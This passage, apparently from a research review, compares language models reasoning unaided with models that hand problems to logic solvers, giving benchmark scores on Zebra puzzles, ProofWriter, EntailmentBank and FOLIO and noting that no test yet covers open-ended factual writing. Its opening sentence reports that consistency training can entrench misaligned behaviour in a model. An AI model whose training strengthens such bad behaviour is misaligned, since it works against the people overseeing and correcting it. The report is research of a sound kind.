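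Training for consistency can affect a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that it suppressed some kinds of bad behaviour and strengthened others.

### Does a verifier help a model that already reasons well?

Experiments by He and Wang suggest that the answer depends on both the model and the task. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with asking the model to write a program for a solver. The solver helped GPT-4o most on Zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house and ask for the full arrangement. On the hard puzzles, it raised accuracy from 8.9% to 62.1%. A puzzle with six houses and six features to match has 720⁶ possible arrangements, or about 10¹⁷. A solver can search these systematically and go back when a guess fails, while a language model can easily lose track of what it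 has tried.

The solver also raised accuracy on arithmetic with large numbers from 69.1% to 78.0%. On ordinary school mathematics, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.6% to 87.7% but raised the score of CodeLlama 13B, a much weaker model, from 22.1% to 38.9%.

On EntailmentBank, where arguments rely on knowledge the text leaves unstated, GPT-4o's score fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when it wrote programs for a solver. The comparison put the solver at a disadvantage because GPT-4o had to write the programs without a worked example. On the Zebra puzzles, a worked example doubled the score for programs in the same language.

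The next table lists these results with others from earlier sections. For training methods, the "without" score comes from the closest comparison that leaves out the logical method, such as ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts. The scores are out of 100, but they measure different things, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Model (year) | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
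| MaxSAT repair | Macaw (2021) | Simple facts | 69.3 | 85.8 |
| Semantic loss, 5% of facts | Macaw-Large (2021) | Simple facts | 72 | 81 |
| Semantic loss, 75% of facts | Macaw-Large (2021) | Simple facts | 97 | 95 |
| Deductive closure training | Llama 2 7B (2023) | True and false claims | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| LogicReward | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Logic and language | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| FoVer process reward model | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 |
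| VeriCoT feedback | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Artificial logic (ProofWriter) | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| FoVer solver checks | GPT-4o (2024) | Artificial logic (ProofWriter) | 43.5 | 89.5 |
| FoVer solver checks | GPT-4o (2024) | Judging real reasoning (StrategyQA) | 79.2 | 59.2 |
| Solver program | GPT-4o (2024) | Zebra puzzles | 28.2 | 71.7 |
| Solver program | GPT-4o (2024) | Science arguments (EntailmentBank) | 81.8 | 27.4 |
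| Solver program | o3-mini (2025) | Artificial logic (ProofWriter) | 88.9 | 94.2 |
| Solver program | o3-mini (2025) | Natural logic problems (FOLIO) | 94.5 | 50.0 |
| Solver program | DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Artificial logic (ProofWriter) | 94.2 | 49.4 |

The large gains come from tasks with explicit rules or simple facts, and from models that did badly on those tasks unaided. On ProofWriter, using a solver doubled GPT-4o's score, added five points to o3-mini's and nearly halved DeepSeek R1's. The translation systems differed, so the strength of the models may not be the only reason for the different results.

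A rough calculation shows why stronger models have less to gain from a solver. If the solver gets the right answer exactly when the translation is right, it raises a model's accuracy only if the model translates problems correctly more often than it solves them in text. DeepSeek R1 solves 94.2% of the ProofWriter problems without a solver. To do better with one on problems of seven sentences, it would have to translate more than 99% of the sentences correctly, assuming its translation errors are independent.

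The newest models in the table date from early 2025, so it can't show what a solver would add to the best models of late 2026. In 2026, CPUNeSy helped with legal questions in its main test but made two other models less accurate. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trained models to call a solver repeatedly while working on a problem. It reports substantial gains, including on problems unlike those in training, but tested only logic problems.

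A verifier can also improve a model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. On hard logic problems, PRoSFI barely changed the share of answers that were correct but more than tripled the share that were both correct and soundly argued. Sound reasoning matters to anyone who has to defend a decision or reuse the argument, even if the final answer would have been the same.

### Open-ended factual writing

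Most of these tests require a short answer that a program can mark, but people often want something longer from a chatbot, such as a summary of a news event or an explanation of a disease. No published test seems to measure whether a formal verifier makes this kind of writing more accurate. VeriCoT's biomedical questions are among the closest tests, and telling the model what had failed changed its accuracy on them by less than two points.

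*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) gives some idea of the difficulty by comparing answers from several models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with summaries of people's replies to the same questions. A language model classified each answer as following from the summary, contradicting it or doing neither. Between 86% and 90% of the answers did neither, and less than 7% contradicted the summary.

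The paper takes the low rate of contradiction as a sign that direct factual conflicts are rare. But a short summary that omits a date can't contradict an invented one, just as the ontology couldn't catch a wrong age for Percy. A solver that used the same summaries as premises would miss the same errors.
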